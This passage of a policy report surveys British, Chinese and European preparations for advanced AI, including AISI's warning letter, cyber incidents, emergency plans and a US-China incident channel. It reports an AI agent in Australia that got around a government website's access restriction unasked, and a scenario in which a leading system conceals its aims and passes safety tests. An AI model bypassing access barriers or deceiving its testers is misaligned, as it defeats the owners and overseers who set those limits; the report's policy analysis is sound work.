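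AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments and supports the prime minister. According to Raconteur, Narayan's job is split between the Cabinet Office and Reynolds's department, which also share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, an investor in British AI companies. These changes gave AI a minister at the Cabinet table, but on the same day it lost the department that had employed most of the people working on it.

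Two men who helped build the British effort objected to the merger. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit and later advised Starmer on AI, called the merger "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Downing Street answered that it would make technology a direct driver of economic growth, and Reynolds argued that it would bring technology closer to industrial policy.

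That answer explains why ministers wanted the merger but doesn't address the objection about staff and time. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million at the start and much more in lost productivity. The initial cost is tolerable, at a little under a quarter of AISI's annual budget, but the lost time could be more serious. In January Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, gave Britain two years to secure a foothold in AI, and industry estimates reported by Raconteur suggest the reorganisation could use up six months of that.

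Hogarth's warning is especially relevant to AISI, whose researchers have turned down much larger salaries elsewhere and can easily leave. But AISI may have fared better in the change than the rest of the old department. It kept testing new models through the autumn, and it now works close to the prime minister, so its warnings are less likely to be held up. Work such as the scenarios' economic analysis is at greater risk, because larger industries tended to crowd out smaller ones in earlier merged departments.

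Burnham defended the promotion in September, when Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from AISI. He said that Narayan's seat in Cabinet had "lifted the level of the conversation about artificial intelligence within Government", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. After an Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence.

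### The Australian incident and the attack on the DWP

On 12 October Narayan gave a speech in west London about what he called "the age of superintelligence". Most of it was about keeping people in charge of machines, but he also described an incident in Australia earlier that year. According to LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. When a government website restricted what it could see, it "found another way in" without being asked to. The Australian government found no evidence of a wider breach and knew of no personal medical records that the agent had opened.

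The harm seems to have been small, but the case raises a problem for anyone who runs a public website. Security staff usually look for people with a motive, such as thieves or spies. Here the user's request was harmless and the agent treated a barrier as one more step in the task, so blocking hostile countries or known criminals would not have stopped it. Narayan concluded that a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable".

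About six weeks later, a cyberattack forced the DWP, which pays pensions and benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack. The written statement in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says only that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI. Speed alone would be weak evidence, since attackers have used ordinary automated software for decades. WSOC-TV reported that the authorities had not found out who was responsible. The attack may have involved an AI agent acting by itself, as in Australia, or a criminal who used a chatbot to write code, and these would call for different defences.

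Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause. He asked the DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled the first.

There was some evidence of a wider trend. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and the comparison doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. But attackers also had much better models than in the spring, so a real increase would not be surprising.

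The government's funding and legislation mainly address this problem. The autumn Budget provided £500 million to test frontier models, pay for cyber defences that use AI, and make schools, hospitals and councils more secure. The last Spending Review had already provided £200 million. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services such as energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT.

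The bill did not cover government services, however, and 10 Downing Street promised an amendment that would commit ministers only to review whether it should. The bill would therefore require a private water company to report an attack like the one on the DWP, but would not require the DWP to do so. The government would be asking private companies to meet a standard it had not yet accepted for itself, although departments can report to one another without a statute.

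### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. AISI's leaders "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them if AI development continues on its current course.

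In that sentence, the directors say only that something *could* happen, and that they are highly uncertain about it. Burnham included the caveat when he spoke to MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Downing Street's press release left it out and quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", which is a stronger claim than AISI made.

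The letter gives two reasons for concern, according to The Straits Times. The first is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which the directors think has recently made recursive self-improvement a much nearer prospect. The second is that the directors know of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This second concern applies even if nobody is sure when such systems will arrive.

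AISI's measurements of cyber skills add some support. ITPro reported that by February 2026 the length of tasks that models could complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from eight. Over two years, tasks become eight times as long if they double every eight months, and about 28 times as long if they double every five. This is good evidence that hacking ability is improving quickly, but only indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement, which also depends on whether AI can choose worthwhile research problems and whether companies have enough computing power to test its ideas.

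Of the scenarios that AISI had helped to write five months before the letter, only Take-Off includes rapid recursive improvement, and it starts in 2029. If that prospect had come much closer by November, departments should at least test their plans against an earlier start, because a cyber upgrade that finishes in 2028 may be in time for a 2029 start but too late for an earlier one.

### A committee with the prime minister in the chair

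Burnham told the same group of MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement included no list of members, no budget and no date for a first meeting.

Even without those details, the committee could fill a gap, because ministers on a Cabinet committee can take decisions that bind the whole government, which neither AISI nor the Government Office for Science can do. If the Treasury wanted a department to save money by handing work to AI agents that security officials considered unsafe, Narayan could argue with the Treasury, but the prime minister could settle the matter. The committee could also require every department to run the five scenarios and report the results, which would make a voluntary exercise a normal part of planning.

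The AI Cabinet Committee is less useful in the first hours of a crisis, because the government already has an emergency committee, COBR, which brings ministers, officials and experts together at short notice. The new committee's job will presumably be to make sure that COBR has a plan, including who would contact a developer and who could order a department to disconnect its AI systems.

The committee depends on the prime minister's attention. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as describing AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that it took the DWP attack and AISI's letter to change this. Because one bad week prompted his interest, it could fade if several weeks pass without another incident. A published work programme would help, because MPs could then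 ask why the committee had missed a deadline.

### The four guardrails of the Manchester Compact

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. He proposed four guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
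2. **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
4. **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Transparency and independent checks are the easiest to turn into an agreement, because a country can show that it has an incident-reporting rule or that auditors have visited a company. The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised outside audits, so the compact would partly extend that commitment. Control is much harder to agree on, because a government cannot guarantee a property that engineers don't know how to produce, and AISI had just told Burnham that nobody has reliable evidence that today's methods will work on much more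 capable systems. A government could promise to stop using a system that failed a control test, but the announced guardrails do not go that far.

The G20 is a better forum for this than a meeting of Britain's allies because it includes both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. But it works by consensus, and President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Any text he would sign might add little to what American companies have already promised. Burnham also accepted that the world couldn't wait until November 2027, The Straits Times reported. AISI was to publish details of possible international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and other countries will be able to draw on its expertise. This help could prove more useful than the compact, since a country can learn to test models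 without waiting for the United States to sign.

Britain's position as host is weaker because it would be urging other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not require. Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* criticised the government for still not having introduced a bill. It called for going further than the manifesto by banning the development of superintelligence and making AISI the regulator. In his announcement a year later, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

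Companies can act without a law. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV. But Anthropic decided both whether to delay and for how long.

### Stress-testing the government's own plans

The scenarios are a fair test of what the government announced in November. In Slow Burn, the cyber reviews and the extra £500 million look worthwhile, because AI-enabled attacks are common and good defences contain them. Better defences are also useful in every other scenario.

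Open Frontier is harder for the compact, which relies on developers being open and letting experts in. Thousands of people could modify a downloaded model after its developer had passed every check. China is also the main supplier outside the United States and Europe in this scenario, so AISI's agreements with Western companies would cover less of the market. The compact fits Augmented Growth much better, because countries there share standards and the remaining problem is finding out who is cheating. AISI's work on standards would therefore be more valuable if it included ways to verify compliance.

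The four guardrails do not cover employment, which is the main problem in Transformation Economy. A committee that heard only from AISI and the cyber agencies would be badly prepared for it, so the Treasury and the DWP would need to take part. In Take-Off, the leading system conceals its aims and might pass a safety test, and British testers would get access to it months late. The government would then need a way to keep essential services running after removing AI from them. The reviews that followed the DWP attack could provide one if they examine how long each department can work without its usual systems, as well as how the attacker got in.

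### The proposal for an Office for Superintelligence

Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank, had proposed a more permanent structure in a June 2025 report. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, it called for an Office for Superintelligence modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that produces Britain's official economic and budget forecasts and judges whether the government is on course to meet its budget targets. The new office would give public bodies expert advice and audit how well prepared the government was. A "superintelligence council" would bring together AI ministers from every department and keep rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Senior officials would have to take AI training.

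The former Conservative leader William Hague wrote the foreword, and the report's supporters included Narayan, then a Labour backbencher. Burnham's changes deliver part of the report's proposal. There is an AI minister at Cabinet, though not one in every department, and the new committee could do much of the council's work. An AI minister for every department would probably have been excessive, since some would have had little to do and all would have needed staff.

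The independent audit is the part of the proposal most worth reviving. AISI examines companies' models and has no general remit to inspect departments. It is also now part of the Cabinet Office, so it would be auditing its own colleagues. The Cabinet Secretary's review of cyber defences has a similar lack of independence, because the civil service will be assessing itself.

Auditing readiness for AI would be harder than checking a budget, where the auditor can compare a forecast with what happened. But an office could ask each department simple questions whose answers it could verify: when it last tested its plans against the scenarios, what it changed as a result, and how many days it could keep paying pensions with its AI systems switched off. Parliament could then see the answers before the next attack. The name "Office for Superintelligence" might need some thought, because the office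 would also deal with less capable software.

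## China's emergency planning and its pursuit of general AI

A Chinese company needs the government's approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, so Beijing can block a release, which neither AISI nor its American counterpart can do. But the approval process mostly checks the content of a model's answers, and does not check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. China has also added AI to the dangers that officials must monitor under its national system for disasters and epidemics. Chinese plans mention human-level AI so briefly that foreign analysts disagree about whether China is trying to build it.

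### What official plans say about general AI

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, used it after a meeting on the economy in April 2023. They called for attention to the development of general AI, good conditions for innovation and precautions against risk. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, so they may well have had chatbots in mind.

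Two years later, at a Politburo study session on AI, President Xi Jinping stressed practical applications and self-reliance. According to a Xinhua report reprinted by the high school affiliated with Shaanxi Normal University (2025), he admitted that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He wanted the country to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software.

That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, turned the emphasis on applications into policy with *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus". The policy covers six fields, including science, industry and public administration. It aims for a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and over 90 percent by 2030. It does not specify whether the rate is a share of people, companies or devices, so officials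 will have some freedom in judging whether the targets are met. It supports research on several approaches to AI but does not mention general AI.

China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, as well as "exploring pathways" to general AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article that examines all 30 of the plan's references to AI, describes this wording as deliberately cautious because it implies neither an early date nor confidence in one method. The plan's section on brain research also calls for a general intelligence system inspired by the brain.

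Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One participant in a LessWrong forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, objected that the Chinese term had appeared in AI plans since 2017 and was better translated as "general-purpose AI". If so, its use in the plan marks much less of a change. Another participant noted that the plan gave AGI only half a sentence in 140 pages, and thought this showed that the drafters did not understand what AGI would mean. The drafters may instead have understood but expected AGI to take longer than five years.

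### BAAI and BIGAI

The science ministry and Beijing's city government backed the founding in 2018 of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit laboratory that brings together researchers from universities and companies. In June 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for any given piece of text, so the comparison overstates its advantage. Private companies have since overtaken BAAI in building frontier models. BAAI is now better known for open-source software, an annual conference and its part in safety talks between Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on a trade blacklist, so American suppliers generally need a licence to sell to it.

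The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is more explicit about pursuing general AI. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had spent most of his career in the United States, returned to China to found it in 2020. He doubts that larger language models will lead to general AI, and wants systems that learn from little data, understand cause and effect, and have their own goals. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated girl that tidies a virtual room and, according to its developers, behaves like a child of three or four.

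Zhu also belongs to a national body that advises the government. In 2023 he called for China to give general AI the priority it once gave nuclear weapons and satellites, but no public plan since then has been as ambitious. BIGAI is good evidence that the Chinese state funds research on general AI. Zhu's approach needs comparatively little computing power and has not produced a leading model, so the institute is weak evidence of a crash programme.

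### Racing to AGI or spreading existing AI

People who believe China is racing to AGI can point to these institutes and to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have named AGI as a goal. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that, in the five-year plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid to lead in AI and other advanced technologies. A government with a secret AGI project would also have no reason to describe it in a public plan.

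The published policies fit the other view better. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritising practical uses across the economy instead of focusing only on frontier innovation. AI Plus sets targets for how widely people use AI, but none for model ability. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, so the official emphasis has moved towards adoption. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati argues that the government's all-in embrace of AI does not guarantee success.

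Spreading AI through the economy and building AGI require many of the same resources. A computing cluster that runs agents for factories could also train a frontier model, and better Chinese chips would help with both. How the government divides scarce chips would therefore be better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its plans. If it took chips from ordinary users so that one developer could carry out a very large training run, that would suggest it was racing to build AGI. The public evidence suggests that the state is prioritising adoption while private companies pursue AGI.

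Whether China is racing to build AGI affects what other governments should prepare for. If Mitre is right about the importance of adoption, China could gain a military or economic advantage without being first to AGI. And if the United States wrongly believes that China is racing, it may speed up its own work and give China a reason to start racing.

### How AI entered the emergency system

China built its present emergency system after the SARS epidemic of 2003, when officials had concealed cases. It is known as "One Plan, Three Systems". The "plan" is a hierarchy of written emergency plans, from the national one down to those of companies and local organisations. The three "systems" are the bodies in charge, the procedures they follow and the laws behind both. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

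1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

This resembles capability-based planning, because the same chain of command and the same duties apply whatever the cause of the emergency.

In February 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed in full. The plan mentions AI once, in a requirement that officials combine information on many subjects, including earthquakes, infectious diseases, unusual financial activity and "AI security", and look for early signs of trouble. In April, Xi told the Politburo that China should have systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. Both AI Plus and the five-year plan repeat this aim.

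Zhang, Kodama and colleagues interpret the mention of AI as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by it (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). That may be reading too much into a long list that also includes traffic conditions and plant pests. The plan's four classes of emergency are natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order, none of which names AI. Cyber incidents count as accidents, so an AI-driven attack on a power grid would fall under that class. It is less clear how officials would classify a model that resisted being shut down but had not yet damaged anything.

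### The duties of officials

The plan is much more specific about what officials must do. Provincial leaders normally take charge of the two most serious levels of emergency, and city or county leaders handle the rest. If an emergency is too much for them, the next higher level of government helps or takes command.

The plan requires local officials to report promptly and forbids them to falsify or conceal information. They must immediately report anything that might become a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the formal threshold. For unlikely but extreme events, they must raise the level of response decisively. Bodies that write emergency plans must hold regular drills, and officials who fail to do so can be held to account.

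An official who suspected that a model was copying itself between data centres would therefore have to report it without waiting for proof. The rule is a response to the problem that officials who expect punishment for an accident have a reason to hide it. But the plan also holds local leaders accountable for how they handle emergencies, so they still have some reason to hide them.

The plan does not name a leader for AI emergencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, under its Communist Party name, coordinates the response to cyber, data and information incidents, and would probably take charge. It also approves chatbots, so it might have to investigate a model it had approved.

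China's draft five-year plan also called for more use of AI in emergency early warning, command and decision-making, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). This could save lives in a flood, but in an emergency caused by AI, responders might have to rely on the same kind of system that had failed.

### The standards committee's guide and the duties of companies

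China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. It circulated a draft in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), an incident's severity depends partly on the importance of the affected services and data, and on the losses to the business. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide has four severity levels, follows the four phases of the emergency law and recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

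A ranking based largely on damage suits data leaks, which do harm immediately, but it is less useful for a model that has learned to help with biological weapons, because the model causes no damage until somebody uses it for that purpose.

The guide is only one of several documents that tell Chinese companies how to prepare.

| Measure | What companies do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, August 2023 | Register public-facing models and pass a security assessment | Binding |
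| Basic Security Requirements, April 2025 | Document training data, test for 31 risks and plan for emergencies | Recommended standard |
| Emergency guide, September 2025 | Monitor services, respond to incidents and review them afterwards | Guidance |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Test models before release and throughout their use | Voluntary promise |

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed the first commitments, and five more joined in July 2025. Outsiders have little evidence that the companies keep their promises. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not released the findings. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, three Chinese companies promised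 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time of the paper. Eight of the twenty signatories in Seoul, including Western companies, had not kept the promise.

In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Within weeks, regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This conflicted with AI Plus, which calls for the same institutions to adopt agents as fast as possible.

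### What is missing before an emergency starts

Zhang and colleagues find that the main gap is in the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. To win approval, a developer has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights, but does not have to check whether the model can help make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers.

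One proposal is for the Chinese government to require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them and which safeguards it will add if a model has them. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that helps amateurs grow a dangerous virus. Regulators would approve a model only if the developer had such a policy and the model had passed the tests. The idea already has some support in China. A February 2024 draft of the Basic Security Requirements told companies to pay attention to self-replication, malware, and chemical and biological weapons.

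The paper's other proposals are for handling an emergency. Developers and officials would have a dedicated channel for reporting incidents, data centres would monitor for signs that a model was copying itself, and everyone involved would rehearse their response. In March 2026 Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for an AI emergency mechanism covering several departments, with regular drills, which suggests that the existing arrangements were not enough.

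Adding tests to a licence that companies already need would be easier than creating a new licence, as the United States or Britain would have to do. But the licence applies to services for the public, so it would not cover a model that caused damage inside a laboratory, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their best models, which AI Plus encourages, and no regulator can withdraw a model once it has been released this way.

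Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies work best against dangers that developers can foresee and measure, and that these policies depend on companies keeping their word. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to put such promises into law.

### China's AI safety institutions

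No single Chinese body does the job of AISI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, comes closest in its technical work. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risks in areas such as hacking, biology and loss of control. The laboratory has also written tests to accompany the framework. Some observers think its methods are becoming more like those used in Britain and the United States.

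The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, examined fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often they let non-professionals produce complete attack code. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, says that testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods fit AI poorly.

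Foreign governments are most likely to meet with the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and serves largely as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. In July 2025, it convened a session at which companies updated their safety commitments.

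AISI and CAISI both test frontier models and maintain contacts with developers and foreign partners. In China, the research bodies that test for catastrophic risks are separate from the regulator that approves models. If the Shanghai laboratory found that a model had crossed a red line, its framework would recommend restrictions, but the developer would have no legal duty to follow them. The Cyberspace Administration could act on the same finding by refusing to register the model. A formal link between the laboratory and the regulator would give China expert testing backed by the power to delay a release, which Britain's Business and Trade Committee has asked for but not received.

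### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026 and agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology.

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
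|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI". The difference hardly matters as long as the American term covers all AI. If Congress defined it more narrowly, an American official might decide that a failure in ordinary software was not an "SI incident" and did not need to be reported through the channel, even though the Chinese side expected a warning.

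On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sharing tests for loss of control would be fairly safe for both countries, since a good test makes a model easier to manage without making it more powerful. Tests for hacking or biological weapons are more sensitive, and the NSA keeps its own cyber tests classified.

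Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump and Xi still met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. These positions are compatible as long as the two countries only exchange information, but they would conflict if China asked for common limits on what developers may build.

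The day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more decisions, but being "involved" is a weaker condition than being in control.

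The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The warning channel needs more detail before either country can rely on it. The September announcement of the channel does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name the people who would answer. Who answers matters because a hotline is useless if one side ignores it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

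If an American company lost control of an agent that then spread to servers in China, a warning within the hour would let Chinese operators disconnect those servers. But giving that warning would also mean admitting that the company's security had failed, and American officials would be tempted to wait until they knew more. Under China's emergency plan, officials are already supposed to report a possible major emergency before it meets the formal threshold. The two governments could adopt the same rule for the channel.

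## The European Union and the proposal for a preparedness plan

Like China, the European Union can keep an AI model off its market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to inspect the most capable models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. But the Commission has few people to inspect them, European companies build almost no frontier models, and nobody in Brussels has the job of planning for AGI as a whole. In December 2025 researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a nonprofit think tank, urged the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to order a report as the basis for a preparedness plan. She does not appear to have done so, although several other reports in 2026 dealt with parts of the subject.

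### Why AGI might arrive by 2040

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people "at most economically useful cognitive work". A system could meet this definition without being able to fold laundry, so the standard is much lower than the China commission's. They think such systems could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Von der Leyen had already predicted faster progress at a budget conference in 2025, when she said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year".

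The argument starts from what AI models could do in 2025. They won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Test results alone therefore do not show that AGI is close. But five years earlier, OpenAI's GPT-3 had struggled to multiply three-digit numbers.

The proposal cites a 2023 review in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

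| Type of forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models with explicit assumptions | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Judgement of experts and forecasters | 25% | 57% | 88% |

Both rows put less than a third of the probability between 2030 and 2050, so the window of 2030 to 2040 does not follow from these figures. The paper also considers how quickly forecasts have moved. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024, forecasters there gave it an even chance of arriving by 2031. However, the same impressive chatbots may have swayed all the forecasters.

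The last step is to ask whether a shortage could stop progress first. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for training about fivefold each year, and better methods made each unit of it about three times as productive, for a combined 15-fold annual increase in effective computing power.

Data looked like the first limit, since by late 2024 models were training on most of the good text on the internet. Developers have partly avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a software check. Electricity is another possible limit. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity.

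Negele and colleagues conclude that such limits might slow progress but that none would clearly stop it. Like Buchanan's appeal to scaling laws, this does not show that larger models will become AGI. Negele and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may need several fundamental advances, and claim only that its early arrival is plausible enough to deserve serious attention.

### Computing power, talent and capital

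AGI could divide countries into those that build it and those that rely on others for it. If European companies came to depend on foreign AGI, its suppliers could threaten to withdraw it to win concessions on trade or defence. This worry has become less theoretical since the United States limited foreign access to models in 2026.

Negele and colleagues estimate that the EU has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75 percent in the United States and 14 percent in China. The data covers only 10 to 20 percent of AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be a counting error. Industrial electricity cost more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States in 2023, which makes the gap expensive to close.

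Europe trains many AI researchers, but many of the best leave. In 2022, only about 8 percent of the top tier worked in continental Europe, while most worked in the United States. Those who stay are spread over many small centres, so they have fewer chances to learn from one another.

Capital is scarce too. EU start-ups attracted roughly $2 billion of the $35 billion invested in AI start-ups in the first half of 2024, or about 6 percent. One reason is that pension funds, which are among the few investors that can wait many years for a return, are small in the EU. They held assets worth 32 percent of GDP in 2022, compared with 142 percent in the United States.

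The EU has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American developers want access to Europe's 440 million consumers. But ASML depends on American technology, including lasers from a division in the United States, and Europe relies on America for cloud computing and defence. If the EU cut off ASML's exports to pressure Washington, it could lose more than it gained.

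### The report that von der Leyen would order

The RAND Europe proposal is for a study, not a finished set of policies, and it gives several reasons for studying first. Hundreds of billions spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changes, and there may be no time to correct a mistake. AGI would also affect defence, tax and industry at once, so separate plans could conflict. The study would address three questions.

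1. **How can Europe benefit from AGI and stay sovereign?** The study would sort uses of AI by how much European control they need. Military systems and power grids might need full control, while an office assistant could come from abroad. It would then estimate how many data centres this requires, decide whether Europe should build frontier models itself, and prepare for a cut in American chip supplies.
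2. **How can institutions and societies cope with rapid change?** This part covers government expertise, defence against AI-enabled attacks, and taxes and welfare if work disappears. It would also specify what should trigger faster decisions, such as models that work alone on month-long tasks or a credible demonstration of catastrophic misuse.
3. **How can Europe make the world more stable?** The EU would choose its allies and its aims for international rules. It might also develop hardware that lets the United States and China check whether the other is keeping an agreement.

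The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, and would have about six months to produce the plan. The team would include specialists from frontier AI companies, at salaries possibly several times the normal EU scale. These specialists would have a conflict of interest because their employers would gain from many of the possible recommendations. The proposed American reserve of experts would face the same problem. The lead author would present the plan to the European Council, where national leaders meet, and every recommendation would have a named owner and a deadline.

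The proposed plan is modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. This is a slightly awkward choice, because the EU had fully carried out only 43 of his 383 recommendations a year later. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) found that the weaknesses he identified were still largely unresolved. Negele and colleagues reply that Draghi changed how Europeans discuss competitiveness and made inaction harder to defend. That defence is reasonable for a report on slow economic decline, but it is less convincing for AGI, where they think time may be short.

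In *AI preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations has since proposed twenty policy options of its own, which it expects to work in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off in which AI automates its own improvement. Governments could adopt such no-regrets options without waiting for an official study.

### What the AI Office can demand from developers

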